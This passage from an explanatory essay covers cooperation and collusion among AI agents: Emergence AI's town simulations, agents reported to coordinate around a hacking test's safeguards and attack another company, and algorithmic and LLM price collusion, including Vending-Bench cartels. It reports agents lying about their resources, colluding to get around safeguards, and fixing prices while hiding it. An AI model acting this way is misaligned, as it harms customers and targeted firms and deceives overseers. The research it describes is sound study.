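| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 |
| All four models | 3 | 237 or 352 | 12 |

(For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes, while Emergence AI's post gives 352.)

Survival is a poor measure of cooperation. The Gemini agents committed hundreds of crimes and all survived, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed almost none but died because they didn't take the actions needed to get energy.

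Crime isn't a good measure of defection either, since defection has to benefit the defector. The 237 crimes in the mixed town consisted of 158 punches, 55 cases of arson and 24 thefts. Only the thefts clearly benefited the offender. Punching a neighbour or burning down the library might help an agent indirectly, but that needs evidence.

The clearest attempts at exploitation were in the most peaceful town. Claude agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down without help, although the town's records showed that they still had credits. Such false claims only work if other agents are willing to help. A count of crimes would not have included them, and they could not have occurred in a game whose only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". Open-ended simulations are valuable for finding such behaviour, which researchers can then study in a more controlled experiment.

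In the mixed town, the agent Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Mira wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Akkil and colleagues attribute 102 of the town's crimes to Mira, so its removal may have benefited the other agents, but Mira didn't give that as the reason in the diary entry.

### Did the agents learn from their neighbours?

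Emergence AI reports in a post that Claude agents, which were peaceful among themselves, adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town, and suggests that safe agents can pick up unsafe norms from others. The change looks much less dramatic in Akkil and colleagues' figures, where the two Claude agents committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

The evidence for good influence is a little stronger. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed one. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and how often an agent commits crimes may depend on how long it lives, whom it meets and whether another agent hits it first. Agents running the same model also behaved very differently. The three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114, 102 and 3 crimes.

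Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the researchers think the models committed crimes because they had plenty of time to develop distinct personalities. But the Grok agents committed 183 crimes in about four days.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town "several times" but don't say how many, and their figures come from one run per town. They report that the broad outcomes were consistent, though the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and treat the results as illustrations rather than evidence of causes. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

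A single run of a simulation can be misleading. In GovSim, GPT-4o's community lasted the year in 8 of 15 runs, so any one run was about equally likely to end in stability or collapse. Putting ten agents in a town doesn't make up for having only one run, because the agents influence each other. One fire can start a feud that involves all of them, so the ten agents are closer to one observation than to ten.

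Emergence AI has since published a second experiment, which ran seven towns for 16 days and added shocks such as phishing attacks and disinformation. According to 杨's Chinese news report *AI模拟实验现失控行为*, agents in one scenario accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents can vote each other out, their ability to act together also makes false accusations more dangerous.

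### Agents that gave up their own chances

Something similar to self-sacrifice has also occurred outside simulated societies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to study an incident at OpenAI, which it describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately on a test of hacking skills exchanged messages, looked together for ways around the test's safeguards, and in many cases joined an attack on another company.

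Each agent's goal was to pass its own task. Yet some agents volunteered for experiments that could make them fail, and some of them ended or broke their own runs while giving the others information.

Whether refusing would have been in an agent's interest depends on what it had left to lose. An agent with a probability *p* of passing its task if it carries on gives up that chance by ending its run. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and some thought they had already disqualified themselves. For these agents *p* was close to zero, at least as they saw it. Some agents acted as recruiters and looked for others with little budget left. One recruiter argued that its target had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others.

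In many of these cases, therefore, helping required little sacrifice. The help still needs an explanation, because an agent that cares only about its own score gains nothing by helping others after its run has ended. Before then, self-interest could explain much of the help, since the agents were looking for a method that would work on everyone's task and each could still benefit from contributing. METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers.

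i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. Developers train models to be agreeable, so they may give in to pressure. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of solidarity and self-sacrifice. And some developers may have trained agents in groups, with rewards for a shared objective.

The cases fit more than one of these hypotheses. One agent at first doubted that giving up its remaining time was worthwhile and agreed only after repeated encouragement, which fits the first hypothesis. Pressure is a weaker explanation for the agents that volunteered. Many of the agents also ran on the same model, so they may have treated each other as copies, but the incident offers no way to distinguish this from a habit of helping anyone who asks.

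An experiment like Rehm's could separate some of these causes. Researchers could make the same request of the same agent many times, with and without pressure, and vary how likely the agent was to pass its own task. If it agreed as often when it was likely to pass as when it was unlikely to, it would be giving up something of value. METR couldn't test this on the main model involved because it had no access to that model.

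## Competing sellers: cooperation at customers' expense

When OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026, they harmed the company they attacked. Rival sellers can cooperate at their customers' expense less noticeably, by not undercutting each other's prices. This collusion doesn't require an agreement.

### Two sellers and a tempting price cut

Suppose you and I sell competing drinks that cost us $1 each. Some customers stay with their favourite even if it is dearer, and some buy nothing if both prices are high. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, use a standard formula for this kind of demand. With their numbers and 100 potential customers, our profits in each round are (mine first):

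| | You charge $1.925 | You charge $1.473 |
|---|---|---|
| I charge $1.925 | 33.8, 33.8 | 11.8, 36.8 |
| I charge $1.473 | 36.8, 11.8 | 22.3, 22.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging the high price means cooperating. A monopolist that owned both drinks would charge $1.925. If we can choose any price, the Nash equilibrium is $1.473, which I'll call the competitive price. My best reply to your $1.925 is then about $1.66, which earns me 41.2 and leaves you with 20.0. By the earlier formula, grim trigger can sustain the high price if δ is at least (41.2 − 33.8)/(41.2 − 22.3), or 0.39.

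The table leaves out the customers, who buy 94 drinks at the competitive price and 73 at the high one. Economists usually measure buyers' gains as what the drinks are worth to them minus what they pay. By that measure, our cooperation costs customers 38.8 per round and earns us an extra 22.9 between us, a net loss of 15.9.

Most of the experiments described so far counted only the players' payoffs, and by that standard our high prices are a success. The mechanisms that helped language models cooperate would also help us keep those prices high. We could solve our dilemma by forming a cartel, with a contract requiring anyone who undercuts to pay the other 8. I could then no longer gain by undercutting your price of $1.925.

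### Pricing algorithms that learned by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues had a Q-learner set each seller's price. Each learner chose from 15 prices, ranging from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, with both sellers' prices from the previous round as input. Its discount factor was 0.95. It first chose at random, then gradually explored less. It started with no information about the market, had no instruction to collude, and couldn't communicate with its rival except through prices.

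The researchers measured profit gain on a scale from 0% (the competitive profit) to 100% (the monopoly profit). Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, the average gain ranged from about 70% to 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, the average was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for a single round. Its rival then cut its price too. If both had been charging $1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about $1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the total discounted profit of the seller that made it.

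Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish defection. Two results support this conclusion. The profit gain fell to 16% when the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, which made future losses from punishment count for little. The gain was also small when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so couldn't punish defection.

### Too slow to matter?

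With mid-range settings, the algorithms needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. At five minutes a round, that would take about eight years, and few companies would wait that long.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising much earlier, and that companies could train their software in a simulation before using it. But each pair of algorithms learns its own way of coordinating. When the researchers gave trained algorithms new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which was still tens of thousands of rounds.

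Another objection is that the result depends on the choice of algorithm. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that there is no evidence Q-learning is widely used for pricing and cites work in which Q-learners that explored enough did not collude.

### Was it really punishment?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, and a forced price cut produced the same pattern as before. They then switched off learning and tested whether the pattern was punishment.

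First, they forced one seller to raise its price instead. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival again responded by cutting its own. Sellers could have learned to punish any departure from the usual prices, so this result isn't decisive. But in 914 pairs, the two sellers' rules led back to the same prices from every possible starting point, so prices would have returned to that level after any disturbance.

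In a second, more telling test, the researchers paired each algorithm with a grim-trigger player that began by cooperating. Within four rounds, 77% of the algorithms had undercut it and lost its cooperation for good. They had apparently not learned to avoid provoking a partner that punishes.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated each seller's most profitable series of prices, holding its partner's pricing rule fixed. A single price cut usually didn't raise profit, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but the best series raised it by an average of 17.5%. In all but one pair, at least one seller could gain this way. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their pairs were in a Nash equilibrium, where neither seller can gain by changing its strategy alone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only one price change at a time. Their training also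 differed from the original, but when they trained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the best series still raised profit by 10.4%.

So the high prices are better established than the explanation for them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also proves that, under some conditions, Q-learners can keep prices high without punishment. Customers pay the same whether or not punishment sustains the prices, but the cause affects how long collusion is likely to last. If prices are high only because neither algorithm has found a better strategy, a more capable competitor could bring them down.

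### Language models as sellers

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each copy saw its costs, its recent sales and profits, both sellers' recent prices, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or retaliation, or say that the competitor was a computer program.

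The researchers ran two versions of the prompt 21 times each. One told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other encouraged it to explore, including with risky or aggressive options, and reminded it that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices and profits above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's.

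A merchant could write either prompt without thinking of collusion. The reminder about low prices added no new information, since copies with the first prompt also wrote, in all 20 trials, that a lower price usually sells more. But those copies wrote about avoiding price wars more often than copies with the second prompt did.

To test whether such thoughts affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier rounds and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 4 cents on the scale of the drinks example, and fell by about the same amount when the sentence was about undercutting instead. Both changes also erased the model's other notes, but that can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

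The models didn't always respond as game theory would predict. Fish and colleagues told some copies that earlier profits were better than later ones, which should make undercutting more attractive. The average price barely fell, from $1.689 to $1.685, and the copies wrote about price wars more often. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future made the models think about it more.

In February 2026, they repeated the first version of the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a profit gain of about 43%. The newer model colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, but still kept prices well above the competitive level.

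Asking a model about its intentions is a poor safeguard. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no and called price-fixing illegal and unethical.

### A cartel of vending machines

Fish and colleagues' sellers could communicate only through prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, created by the company Andon Labs, several models run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year, but they can also email each other, trade and send money. Andon Labs tells each model to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. The instruction doesn't mention collusion, but a model could easily read it as permission to collude.

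In a July 2026 round, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. This lowered Sol's margin from 65 to 64 cents a bottle but gave it a chance to take customers from both competitors.

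According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Kimi K3 may have lost sales to undercutting, or it may just have been worse at running a business, and one round isn't enough to tell which. Customers benefit from any broken agreement that lowers prices.

A month earlier, Claude Fable 5 had competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to a summary by NeuronFeed. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

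NeuronFeed also describes Fable 5 refusing an invitation to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Customers could end up paying as much as they would under a cartel, but an investigator who read only the emails would find a refusal.

A model may refuse to join a cartel for reasons other than concern for customers. Andon Labs' post *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Opus 4.8 turning down collusion as "risky and probably against the rules". Andon Labs thinks this model was more worried about consequences than ethics, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had cited ethics and integrity. A model that refuses for fear of punishment might collude if it thought nobody would find out. A model that cares about customers may also collude in a simulation because it believes no real customers will suffer.

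### Separate algorithms and shared suppliers

Suppose instead that you and I pay the same company to set our prices. If its software maximises its clients' combined profit, it will charge $1.925 for both drinks. It doesn't have to learn to cooperate with a rival or punish one, because it controls both prices, just as the single owner in the first section controlled both players. The dilemma returns only if you and I can override its prices.

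These two kinds of collusion leave different evidence. When sellers share a supplier, investigators can examine the contracts, the data clients give it and the goal of its software. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning against adopting pricing software with the understanding that competitors also use it and that it will help stabilise prices. When sellers use separate algorithms, there may be no such understanding to find. Calvano and colleagues point out that antitrust policy usually targets explicit agreements, and that their algorithms left no trace of any agreement.

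Two merchants who happen to use the same language model fall between fully independent sellers and sellers whose prices are set by a single program. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, each copy of the model worked for one seller and couldn't read the other's notes. But the copies had the same training and may have shared a habit of avoiding price wars. The researchers' follow-up work found above-competitive pricing, to varying degrees, in models from Anthropic and Google as well, so the habit isn't unique to one company's models.

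Either kind of collusion is harder to identify in real markets. Fish and colleagues cite 2026 research by Adams and others, which found that AI jobs have grown more than tenfold as a share of all pricing jobs since 2010. Companies that adopted AI pricing also saw their markups grow faster. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that predicts more accurately what customers will pay. It would be more informative to compare markets where one seller uses the software with markets where all of them do.

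Officials have started to warn companies that they can't blame the software. In a speech in May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." But a company may struggle to know what its model is doing, especially if a small change to the prompt can raise prices.

Calvano and colleagues suggest that authorities obtain companies' pricing algorithms and test them in a simulated copy of the market. This would be easier than testing human managers, but the authorities would have to decide what to look for. If they required proof that the algorithms punish price cuts, they might clear Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers, whose customers paid well above the competitive price.
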